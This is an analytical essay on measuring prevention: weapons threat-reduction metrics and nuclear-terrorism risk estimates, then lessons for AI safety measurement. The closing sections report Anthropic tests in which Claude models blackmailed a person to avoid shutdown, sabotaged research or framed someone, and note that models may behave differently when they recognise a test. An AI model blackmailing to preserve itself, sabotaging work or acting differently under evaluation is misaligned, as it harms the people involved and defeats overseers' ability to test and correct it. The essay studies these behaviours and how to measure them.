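The biological program had already run large exercises in countries such as Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Local staff had to recognize a disease in people and animals, collect samples, get them safely to the right laboratory, diagnose the disease, report it, and destroy or lock up the agent. These exercises tested the whole process, including moving samples between well-equipped laboratories, which can't be measured by counting laboratories.

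Preparation took about a year, however, and the committee noted that all the American organizations involved worked to help the countries pass. The exercises therefore measured what staff could do at their best after months of practice, rather than their routine performance. When the department first applied its new metrics, one country's assessment differed from its exercise result, although the two sets of metrics were very similar. The committee saw this as a reason to combine the two sets. The difference also suggests that a small change in method can alter a country's grade.

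### Working with swing weights

The committee recommended setting priorities by swing weighting, which gives a metric a high weight if it is important and its results could still vary a lot. The committee's example was a car buyer who cares deeply about safety. If the buyer will consider cars with safety ratings from one to five stars, safety might get 20 percent of the total weight. If the buyer has already ruled out every car with fewer than five stars, safety gets zero because it no longer helps in choosing between the cars, even though it matters as much as before.

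For the biological program, the committee judged importance by how directly a metric reflected a reduction in the threat, and variation by the gap between the capability a country had and the one it needed. It gave the top metrics 100 points and scored the rest against them. These were illustrative numbers, not official ones. To turn the points *f* into percentages, each is divided by the total:

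*wᵢ* = 100 × *fᵢ* / (*f₁* + *f₂* + … + *f₁₀*)

The ten weights sum to 356, so a metric with 100 points gets 100/356, or 28 percent.

| Metric | Points | Share of all ten | Share without consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidate dangerous pathogens in fewer places | 100 | 28.1% | – |
| Secure dangerous pathogens | 100 | 28.1% | 39.1% |
| Partner's budget to keep the work going | 50 | 14.0% | 19.5% |
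| Copies of strains sent to the United States | 50 | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| Demonstrated detection and timely reporting | 25 | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| Major safety and security plans | 10 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Research that fits national and international priorities | 10 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Other detection and reporting | 5 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Other important plans | 5 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| All remaining plans | 1 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

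A country that has done everything except consolidate and secure its pathogens would score 80 percent if all ten metrics counted equally. With the committee's weights it scores 44 percent, which is much more sensible. The five metrics with the lowest weights together make up less than 9 percent of the total, so managers could stop collecting them and lose little.

The last column gives the weights after every country has consolidated its pathogens and the consolidation metric is dropped because it no longer distinguishes between countries. The total falls to 256 points, and each remaining share rises by the same proportion. Security goes from 28 to 39 percent, still twice its share of the budget. But a manager could also drop the metric early to inflate a score. A country that had met every goal except consolidation would go from 72 to 100 percent with no change in any laboratory.

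Adding up the scores also assumes that the value of one achievement does not depend on another, and the committee warned that this may be false. For example, a country that moves all its strains into one badly guarded building earns 28 percent for consolidating them, even though a single break-in could now reach everything. The weights are also partly judgments. Because they are written down, an epidemiologist can see that the committee gave a partner's budget twice the weight of demonstrated detection and reporting, and could reasonably argue for the reverse.

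### What the biological program did next

The biological program asked RAND, a research organization, to turn the Academy's advice into a working system. *Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework* (Kharaishvili, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reports that RAND proposed 73 metrics in 2014. The program's doctors, veterinarians, laboratory scientists and other specialists then considered whether each was practical, and officials tested the system in two countries and later in 21. The program introduced it in 2016 and has reviewed its partner countries every year since 2017.

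The system has 24 metrics supported by 170 indicators, far more than the 11 metrics the Academy had thought sufficient. It groups them under seven headings, such as laboratory diagnosis and securing pathogens, so Congress can read a few summary scores while project officers use the details. It scores human and animal health separately.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The country has basic equipment or documents at most |
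| 2 | It has the main equipment, procedures and training materials |
| 3 | Its staff consistently show that they can use them |
| 4 | It can keep the work going |
| 5 | It helps other countries in the region |

The most useful boundary is between scores 2 and 3, where a country has to show that it can use what it received. The Academy had asked for a measure of this ability, which a count of laboratories built could not provide. The step from 4 to 5 is less convincing as a measure of threat. A small country could keep its pathogens perfectly secure and never score 5 because it runs no courses for its neighbors.

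The program also needed a way to assess countries that have no outbreaks. It rejected a metric based on the share of suspected outbreaks that a country had investigated, partly because it might penalize countries with fewer of them. Instead, officials either look for a written report of an investigation or test the country in an exercise.

Each country gets four scores: its starting point, its current level, a target the program considers realistic with the money available, and its potential, which is what it could achieve in five years if money, law and politics were no obstacle. Suppose a country started at 1.8 and has reached 2.6, with a target of 2.8 and a potential of 4.0. It has covered 80 percent of the distance to its target but only 36 percent of the distance to its potential. Since the target depends on funding, a budget cut could lower it and make the country look closer to success.

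The starting score provides the baseline the Academy wanted, but the published framework includes no comparison with countries or laboratories outside the program. A rising score could therefore reflect American help, the country's own spending or work by other donors. Some of the annual reviews are desk exercises within the program, and outside evaluators conduct others in the country.

Kharaishvili and colleagues report that most partner countries were making the expected gradual progress, and that the system also detects decline. The program does not publish its scores, so readers cannot check either claim, and one of the four authors managed part of the program at DTRA. Kharaishvili and colleagues also acknowledge that the system did not yet consistently measure effects across a whole region. Other parts of the Nunn-Lugar program were revising their own metrics in similar ways.

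## Can the risk that was averted be put into a number?

The cost of the threat reduction programs is on record, but nobody knows how much they lowered the chance of a nuclear attack. Analysts can estimate how large a reduction would have justified the cost, and it is probably under one percentage point. Whether the programs achieved even that depends partly on how likely an attack was to begin with, and published estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of hundreds of millions.

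### The cut in risk that would repay the cost

Economists value prevention by its expected benefit, which is the damage an event would do multiplied by the fall in its probability. Subtracting the cost gives the net benefit:

*Net benefit* = (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *D* − *C*

Here *p₀* is the probability of an attack without the programs, *p₁* is the probability with them, *D* is the damage and *C* is the cost. If a $1 million program cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss from 3 percent to 2 percent, it saves $10 million on average, for a net benefit of $9 million.

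Only *C* is reasonably firm for the threat reduction programs. Congress had authorized $4.7 billion by 2000, according to Johnson. Analysts can estimate *D* only roughly. The probability without the programs is a counterfactual, and even the probability with them is a matter of opinion, because no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb.

Break-even analysis avoids this problem by calculating how much the programs would have to reduce the probability of a detonation for their net benefit to be zero. That reduction is the programs' cost, *C*, divided by the damage from one detonation, *D*. If we assume for illustration that a detonation would do $1 trillion of damage, the programs cover their $4.7 billion cost by reducing its probability by 0.47 percentage points, or about 1 in 213. This is the reduction over the whole period in which the programs have an effect, not a yearly figure.

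Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, used an estimate of $4 trillion for the damage. He meant this to cover the destruction itself and at least part of the worldwide economic and political upheaval that would follow. The table shows a range of damage estimates and also includes the $30 billion that the Baker-Cutler task force proposed in 2001.

| Damage from one detonation | Cut needed to repay $4.7 billion | Cut needed to repay $30 billion |
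|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 4.7 points | 30 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.47 points | 3 points |
| $4 trillion | 0.12 points | 0.75 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.05 points | 0.3 points |

The physical destruction is easier to estimate than the economic and political upheaval that would follow. Bunn and Roth (2017) put the yield of a crude terrorist bomb at up to 10 kilotons, equal to 10,000 tons of conventional explosive. The political scientist John Mueller, a prominent skeptic about nuclear terrorism, points out in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the blast of a Hiroshima-size device would destroy about 1 percent of New York City's area. Most of the difference between the rows therefore comes from guesses about how markets and governments would react. A war begun in response could cost more than the damage from the bomb.

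### Why a pass is not evidence

The threshold of 0.12 points is calculated only from the budget and the damage, so it doesn't show whether the program reduced the risk. It would have been the same if the Energy Department had spent its share on fences around empty warehouses. Defenders of a program may still be tempted to treat the threshold as met because it looks easy to meet. With damage of $4 trillion, any $4 million project repays its cost by cutting the probability by one in a million, and an auditor could not tell whether a project had made a cut that small.

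Even if a program passes the test, the same money might have reduced risk more elsewhere, for instance in police work against smugglers. The test can also understate a program's value, because it leaves out every benefit except preventing one detonation.

The threshold is more useful for checking whether the programs could have repaid their cost at all, since they could not remove more risk than there was. If the chance of an attack without them was 5 percent, they had to remove about a fortieth of that risk to repay their cost, assuming an attack would cost $4 trillion. If the chance was 0.05 percent, they could not have repaid it even by removing all of the risk. In a 2005 paper excerpted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), Pinker called weighing the costs and benefits of defense "a meaningless exercise" without an assessment of how likely an attack is. That goes slightly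 too far, since the threshold is worth knowing even without one, but some estimate of the original risk is unavoidable.

### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn broke the risk into parts that people could debate separately. He started with the terrorist groups that want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. Each year, each group has some probability of seriously trying to acquire a weapon or the material for one, by one of four routes. If the group succeeds, it must still build a working bomb, then deliver and detonate it.

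In simplified notation, let *s* be the chance that one attempt ends in a detonation:

*s* = (sum over the four routes of *chance of choosing it* × *chance that it works*) × *w* × *d*

where *w* is the chance of turning what the group acquired into a working bomb, and *d* is the chance of delivering and detonating it. With *N* groups that each make an attempt with probability *a* in a given year, the expected number of attempts is *A* = *N* × *a*, and the yearly probability of at least one attack is:

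*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*A*

Bunn's example has two groups, each with a 30 percent chance of an attempt in any year, so *A* is 0.6. He set *w* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.7. The table gives the figures he thought plausible for the routes in 2006, then his figures after a hypothetical round of security upgrades.

| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance that it works | Product | Chance after upgrades | Product after upgrades |
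|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| Supplied by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.20** | | **0.111** |

Before the upgrades, *s* is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6 percent. The yearly risk is 1 − 0.944^0.6, about 3.4 percent, which compounds to 29 percent over ten years. Multiplying that by $4 trillion gives an expected loss of $1.17 trillion a decade.

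Bunn assumed that better site security would halve the success rate of both kinds of theft. It would cut the success rate of black-market attempts by only 40 percent, because upgrades cannot recover material already stolen. It would also discourage some groups from trying, which lowers *a* by a fifth, from 0.30 to 0.24. The ten-year risk then falls from 29 to 14 percent. At $4 trillion, the difference is worth about $600 billion.

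Bunn offered these reductions as an illustration. They did not come from tests at real sites, and he invited readers to substitute their own numbers. He said the true effect could be larger if the upgrades fixed a few very bad sites, because thieves look for the weakest one. But it could be smaller if a determined group responded to better guards by recruiting more people or a second insider.

He also argued that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with enough for ten, since a terrorist needs only enough for one. This partly supports the Energy Department's decision to count secured buildings instead of tonnes of material.

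The result is sensitive even to inputs supported by some evidence. Bunn estimated that there were three to six known attempts to acquire a nuclear weapon or material over 15 years. If those were the only attempts, there would be two to four a decade instead of six, and the ten-year risk would be between 11 and 21 percent. If many attempts went undetected and each group had a 40 percent chance of making one each year, the risk would be 37 percent.

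One of Bunn's comparisons contains an apparent slip. He calculated that a modestly successful counterterrorism effort, which removed a fifth of the groups and cut the success rate of the rest by 40 percent, would reduce the ten-year risk to 9.4 percent, a clearly better result than the security upgrades would achieve. But he seems to have applied the 40 percent cut to the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of to the 5.6 percent chance that an attempt succeeds. Correcting this gives a ten-year risk of about 15 percent, almost the same as for the upgrades.

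### Lugar's survey of experts

Senator Lugar tried a more direct method. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent questions to 132 specialists in security and nonproliferation, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports an average estimate of 29.2 percent for the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years.

Later writers often misdescribed the question. Lugar had asked about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", which included attacks by governments and attacks outside the United States. Pinker's paper, for example, wrongly presented the answer as the chance of an attack on the United States. In response to a separate question, 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack, but we cannot tell from this how each respondent divided the probability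 between the two.

The match with Bunn's 29 percent is no confirmation of either figure. Bunn himself called it chance, and his model covers only terrorists.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show. The 79 who answered gave estimates from zero to 100 percent, with a median of 20. Four people thought an attack certain, and their answers alone account for 5 of the average's 29 points. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, noticed that 13 people gave answers from 50 to 59 percent, while only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. They suspect that many of the 13 wrote exactly 50. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. If all 13 meant that, leaving them out would lower the average to about 25 percent.

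Lugar chose the survey respondents himself, including Nunn and Ashton Carter, who had helped create the program. No respondent thought their own country was spending too much on nonproliferation. Booker and colleagues quote critics who argue that security experts tend to overstate threats, because worried people enter the field and a larger threat makes their knowledge more valuable. Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Even so, Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, and only 14 of them openly criticized its methods or results.

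### Mueller's twenty hurdles

Mueller divided the terrorists' task much more finely than Bunn, counting 20 hurdles on the route he considers most promising for them. They must corrupt insiders without being betrayed, get enough material out and carry it across borders, perhaps while police pursue them. They then need a workshop and a team of skilled people who can disappear from ordinary life without arousing suspicion. The bomb may weigh a ton or more, and they still have to smuggle it into the target country and make it work.

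If terrorists have a 50 percent chance at each hurdle, a figure Mueller considers heavily biased in their favor, fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds. If their chance is one in three, about one attempt in 3.5 billion succeeds. He thinks a finished bomb is even harder to get, because governments guard their weapons closely and would be afraid to give one away.

The value of prevention depends heavily on which of these figures is used. With Bunn's six attempts a decade and damage of $4 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt gives an expected loss of about $23 million a decade. At one in 3.5 billion, the expected loss is about $7,000. At either probability, the programs could not have repaid their cost by preventing terrorist bombs.

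The two men's estimates differ less at each hurdle than they do in total. A group with an 87 percent chance of clearing each of 20 hurdles would have Bunn's 5.6 percent chance of clearing them all.

| Chance at each of 20 hurdles | Chance that the whole attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 87% | About 6% |
| 95% | 36% |

Nobody can determine by reasoning alone whether the chance of bribing a guard is 87 percent or 50 percent, yet choosing one figure over the other changes the final estimate by a factor of nearly 60,000.

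The two also disagree about how hard it is to build a bomb. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study which concluded that a small group with a modest machine shop and no access to secret literature might be able to make a crude one. Mueller cites two Swiss physicists who think a group without state support could hardly do so. He also quotes Stephen Younger, a former director of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, who called the idea "farfetched at best". No group is known to have tried with real fissile material, so both sides rely on expert judgment.

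As evidence of al-Qaeda's intentions, Mueller notes that files on a computer the group left in Afghanistan showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical work. But Bunn counts al-Qaeda among the groups that had seriously tried to buy a bomb or its material. As far as anyone knows, all of the three to six attempts on his list failed. Those failures fit Mueller's view, but they would also be unsurprising if Bunn were right. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail is 51 percent for three attempts and 26 percent for six.

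### Are the hurdles independent?

Mueller's multiplication is correct if each number is the chance that a group clears a hurdle after clearing all the earlier ones. His assumption that this chance stays at 50 percent throughout is doubtful. A group that has found a reliable smuggler, bribed the right guard and crossed two borders has shown unusual skill, and should do better than a beginner at the next hurdle.

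Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50 percent chance at every hurdle and the hundredth has a 95 percent chance. The average chance at the first hurdle is still just above 50 percent. But the chance that a randomly chosen group clears all 20 is about 1 in 280, because the one capable group accounts for nearly all the successes. At six attempts a decade and $4 trillion of damage, the expected loss is now $85 billion a decade instead of $23 million. The programs would recover their $4.7 billion cost by removing about 6 percent of one decade's expected loss.

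Dependence between stages can also work against the terrorists. If guards discover the theft, the police will be looking for the material at every later stage, and smugglers may report the group to collect a reward. A group may also get a second try at some hurdles, such as finding a machinist, but not at others, such as escaping from a guarded site.

The number of hurdles is partly a matter of taste. If Mueller had divided the same work into ten hurdles and kept the 50 percent chance of clearing each one, his answer would have been 1 in 1,024. Bunn's model has the opposite weakness, because it gives the whole job of building a bomb a single probability of 40 percent, which makes it easy to forget how many steps have to succeed.

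Mueller accepts that even a very unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention, and that efforts to reduce its probability further may be justified. But he argues that at some point the probability becomes small enough to live with. He observes that Americans do not worry about Britain's submarine missiles, although the missiles could kill millions of Americans. The comparison supports ignoring a one-in-a-billion risk, but it gives no reason to believe that the risk in question is that small.

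Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, conclude from such disagreements that no meaningful number exists. They say estimates of the yearly probability range from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the low figure, Mueller's lowest in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, is for a single attempt, and the high one, from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, is for a decade. If both are converted to yearly rates, using Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year, they still differ by a factor of about 400 million.

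Downes and Hobbs would keep the models but use them to find disagreements that deserve research. That is sensible. For the theft hurdle, tests at guarded sites could improve the estimates, but nobody can safely test whether a terrorist group can build a bomb. The government still has to set a budget, though, and an official who rejects a $4.7 billion program because the risk can't be measured has acted as if the possible reduction in risk were worth less than $4.7 billion.

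### What the quiet years can tell us

The ten years Lugar had asked the experts about ended in 2015 without a nuclear attack. That outcome had a 70.8 percent chance if the experts' average estimate of 29.2 percent was right, and was practically certain if Mueller was right. It was therefore about 1.4 times as likely on Mueller's view as on the experts' (1 divided by 0.708, the likelihood ratio). Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 2005 should have given Mueller's a 59 percent chance in 2015.

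That is a small change. It would take nearly nine quiet decades to reach odds of twenty to one against the experts' average. Booker and colleagues also found a modest change when they used a different method, treating the spread of answers as a starting belief and updating it on one quiet decade. The average fell from 29.2 to 23.2 percent. They offer this only as an illustration because of how Lugar had collected the answers.

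Booker and colleagues also call the experts poor predictors, partly because so few of them answered zero. This is too harsh on the nuclear question. Someone who puts the chance of an attack within a decade at 20 percent expects no attack in four decades out of five. The absence of an attack proves wrong only the four respondents who were certain there would be one.

Another of Lugar's questions gives better evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. He asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and the average answer was four. Only 8 of the 77 people who answered expected fewer than two. North Korea held its first nuclear test in 2006, and no other country had followed by 2015. One respondent had already called the group's answers "pessimistic findings" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (December 2009). Since the panel overestimated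 how many states would acquire nuclear weapons, it may well have overestimated the risk of nuclear attack too, although the two have different causes.

The quiet years count more heavily against higher forecasts. Arms Control Wonk (2007) discusses the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of 20 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of ten quiet years was only 11 percent, so they favor the skeptic by about nine to one.

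Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack in the coming decade was more likely than not, and he lost a bet of $51 against his colleagues' $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb by the end of 2014. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), he compared the result to one toss of a slightly weighted coin, from which nobody could conclude much, and again put the odds at 51 percent or higher, this time for the period up to the end of 2024. No attack happened in that period either. If the chance of an attack is 51 percent per decade, the chance of two decades without one is 24 percent. Someone who began by trusting Allison and Mueller equally should now give Allison's view about a one in five chance of being right.

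Allison's 2004 forecast applied only if governments did not take significant further preventive action. They did take some, so his forecast is as hard to test as Lugar's 1996 warning to the Senate.

Years without an attack give the least information about the low probabilities that matter most for the break-even test. If an attack would cause $4 trillion of damage, a 1 percent risk per decade is an expected loss of $40 billion, many times what the programs would have to prevent to break even. Yet someone comparing that 1 percent risk with zero risk, starting from even odds, would need about 3,000 years without an attack to reach odds of twenty to one in favor of zero.

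### One program's share of the credit

All these forecasts describe the danger that remained while the threat reduction programs were running. Lugar's experts gave their estimates 13 years after Nunn-Lugar began, and nobody asked them what the risk would have been without it. Even if their 29.2 percent were exactly right, we would know only *p₁*, not *p₀*.

If the risk did fall, many things could have caused it. Allison lists the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, larger intelligence budgets, tighter borders, the removal of all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and the conversion or closure of more than 50 research reactors. Threat reduction money contributed to only some of these. Russia's economic recovery is another possible cause.

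Even if the risk were fully known, it would still be unclear how to divide it, because the probabilities are multiplied together. Bunn's two examples show this once the error in the counterterrorism figure is corrected.

| What governments do | Ten-year risk | Fall from 29.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Security upgrades only | 14.1% | 15.2 points |
| Counterterrorism only | 15.1% | 14.1 points |
| Both | 7.0% | 22.3 points |

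If each agency claims the reduction it would have achieved alone, the two claims add up to 29.3 points, slightly more than the entire original risk, even though 7 points remain. The upgrades removed 15.2 points if they came first, but only 8.2 if counterterrorism came first. Their share of the total reduction is therefore anywhere from 37 to 68 percent, depending only on which reduction is subtracted first.

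Comparing Bunn's $600 billion with the whole $4.7 billion would also be wrong. In Johnson's breakdown, the Energy Department's security upgrades accounted for only about $0.7 billion. Another $1.3 billion went to work on missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles, and Bunn's model does not cover missile silos. To value that work, an analyst would need to know the chance of a nuclear war or an accidental launch with and without the silos.

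## What can work on AI risk take from these measures?

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Soskis's review, introduced its AI policy grants with the story of the Nunn-Lugar program. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser described how two foundations had paid for the Harvard study, and called the program an example of how governing a technology "can have a very large impact". He wrote that such stories helped inspire grants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but added in a footnote that he was not suggesting that AI risks resemble loose nukes or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent.

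### Where the comparison comes from

Muehlhauser's main evidence that the program had a large impact was the scorecard. He wrote that the program had dismantled or eliminated 7,616 warheads, but the scorecard listed them only as deactivated. He also quoted Joe Biden calling the program the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history. Biden was speaking in the 1991 Senate debate, before the program had spent any money, and said only that it could become that.

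Open Philanthropy's interest in the case grew out of a wider project. *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project* (Soskis, 2015) explains that the charity evaluator GiveWell wanted to learn what kinds of giving might work in the future by studying what had worked in the past. The weakness of this approach is that a collection of famous successes doesn't show how often similar grants failed. The successes can also look less impressive when studied closely. Open Philanthropy had repeatedly heard that a health care program for homeless people was one of philanthropy's most clear-cut achievements. After studying it, Soskis still gave the donors significant credit but found that the story was more complicated.

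Soskis's Nunn-Lugar review is narrower than its use in AI grantmaking might suggest. He noted that nearly all his sources called the program an enormous success, some because of the weapons counted and others because a catastrophe had not happened. He then set aside whether the program had succeeded and asked how much the foundations had contributed to the law. The review is therefore evidence about how donors can influence Congress, but not about whether the program made a nuclear catastrophe less likely.

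Scholars of AI policy have mostly drawn lessons from nuclear history other than how to measure prevention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas, none of them about measuring prevention: the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examined five international security agreements for lessons about AI, but not Nunn-Lugar.

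The closest precedents in this literature concern cooperation between rivals. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recalls American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that help keep nuclear weapons under control, and suggests that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own sake. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how cooperation could leak secrets or help a rival build more capable systems. Both papers address whether and how to cooperate, but neither compares particular nuclear measures with particular AI measures. That comparison is an inference from the records of both fields, and it should be judged by how well each pair of measures matches.

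### What people count in AI safety

| Kind | AI measure | Nearest nuclear measure | Outcome it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Money granted | Money spent on threat reduction | Useful work that nobody would otherwise have done |
| Activity | Papers and briefings | Research projects at the science centers | Better decisions by companies and governments |
| Activity | People trained | Weapons scientists paid | More skilled people working on safety |
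| Safeguard | Published safety frameworks | Written security rules | Companies holding back or protecting dangerous models |
| Safeguard | Security of model weights | Locks and guards at nuclear sites | Fewer stolen models |
| Performance | Evaluations and audits | Break-in tests and outbreak exercises | Safe behavior in real use |
| Performance | Incident counts | The IAEA's trafficking record | Fewer harmful failures |

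Activity is the easiest thing to record. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) lists a $443,732 grant, awarded that April, for research on international AI governance and the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy describes a second AI grant by the papers, roundtables and policy briefs the recipients plan to produce, and a third by the fellowships it will support. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that its total giving rose by more than 50 percent, which is an input under the National Academy of Sciences' definitions.

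A funder has to record what it paid for, so none of this is a criticism of the grants. But the Energy Department also counted the scientists it supported, and more than half of those GAO checked had claimed no weapons experience. A count of AI fellows could mislead in a similar way if many of them would have worked on safety anyway, or left the field soon after the fellowship.

Fellowships do allow a better measure. Ganguli compared Soviet scientists just above and just below the threshold for a grant, and an AI safety program that ranks its applicants could do the same. If it compared the last 20 people it accepted with the first 20 it turned down, and checked three years later who was working on AI safety, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way, too wide to be much use. Combining ten such rounds would reduce it to about 10 points. The comparison would measure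 how many people the program added to the field, but not whether their work made AI safer.

Safeguards are more directly related to the danger. In 2025, 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a company will manage severe risks as its models improve. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* reports that companies have implemented them unevenly and that outsiders can hardly verify them. An outsider who reads a framework is in much the same position as the American officials who accepted a Russian site director's certificate that the new equipment was in place.

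Wasil and colleagues give a harsher example of relying on a promise. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. An AI company has far less to hide, but relying on its self-reports could also let violations go unnoticed. A company can also drop its safety framework, whereas demolishing a missile silo is permanent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies dropping their frameworks.

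The closest thing to a public scorecard on AI safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. According to Axios, the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey. Companies across the industry were weakest in preparing for the most extreme dangers.

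eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66 and that no company earned more than a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and all three were among the four companies that had not answered the survey. Their practices may well be poor, but the grade partly measures disclosure, because a company that does good work and publishes nothing would also score badly. NTI's index of nuclear security has much the same limitation.

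The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies. That is a reasonable use of an index and may be the main good the index does. The pressure also gives companies a reason to improve whatever the reviewers can see. If a company raises its grade by publishing a policy it already followed, outsiders learn about the policy, but the danger stays the same.

Anyone who steals a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* counts information security among the safeguards worth funding. As at the nuclear sites, the result of a hired team's attempt to break in is stronger evidence of security than a list of installed protections.

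Evaluations test the model itself, for example whether it can help someone plan a cyberattack, or whether it deceives its operators when it has a reason to. These tests come closest to what the Academy wanted from partner countries, a demonstration of ability instead of a list of equipment. But tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in real use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an expert report. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so they may behave differently when tested, which a missile silo cannot do.

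Incident counts avoid that problem because the failures are real, but like the IAEA's totals, they depend on who reports what. One proposal in Hatz's review would reduce this dependence by having developers decide in advance which events they must report. Counts also need to be compared with how much the systems are used. If incidents rise by half while the number of tasks doubles, the rate per task falls by a quarter.

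### A test that became a target

An experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how a good measure can stop working. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop a kind of misbehavior found in earlier tests. In these tests, a model works on its own inside a fictional organization toward a goal, such as serving American interests, and comes across an unethical way to advance the goal or save itself. In one test, it reads emails showing that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Two other tests give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

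Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait in an average of 22 percent of cases across the three. To lower that rate, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, and trained it on those. This training reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

They then improved the examples by adding instructions for the model to think carefully about ethics and rules as it generated the answers. They removed those instructions before training. The new answers explained why the model should refuse, while many of the old ones had only ignored the temptation. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3 percent, and training on a larger set of them cut it to about 1 percent.

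The last approach used quite different material, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The model itself has nothing to gain and takes no action.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
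| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Situations like the tests, good behavior with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows have equally good test scores, but training on advice used fewer tokens (words or parts of words). The two models differed in a separate automated audit, which covers a much broader range of misbehavior. Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehavior on the audit measures that the researchers had kept separate from that training. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result.

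A model's test score can improve far more than the danger falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of tempting situations resemble the tests, and that a model misbehaves 22 percent of the time both in those situations and in the rest. If training cuts the rate to 1 percent in the situations that resemble the tests and changes nothing elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 22, or about 21 percent. That is a reduction of only about 5 percent, although misbehavior on the tests has fallen by 95 percent.

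Before this training, the model had no specific preparation for the tests, so its behavior on them was a fair clue to its behavior in other unfamiliar situations. Training on near copies of the tests made that inference unreliable. Similarly, if inspectors always tried to enter a uranium store by the north gate, the director could pass their tests by moving all the guards there. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

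A comparison of Anthropic's released models supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the tests and hardly ever resorted to blackmail in them, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on situations like the tests. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the models also differ in many other ways.

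The natural defense is to keep a second test separate from the training, but that test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If researchers try many training recipes and keep whichever scores best, the test is influencing the result even if the model never trains on it. If 20 useless recipes each have a 5 percent chance of scoring well by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A company therefore needs new tests from time to time, preferably some that its training team has not seen. Anthropic's staff designed both the training and the tests here, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests miss.

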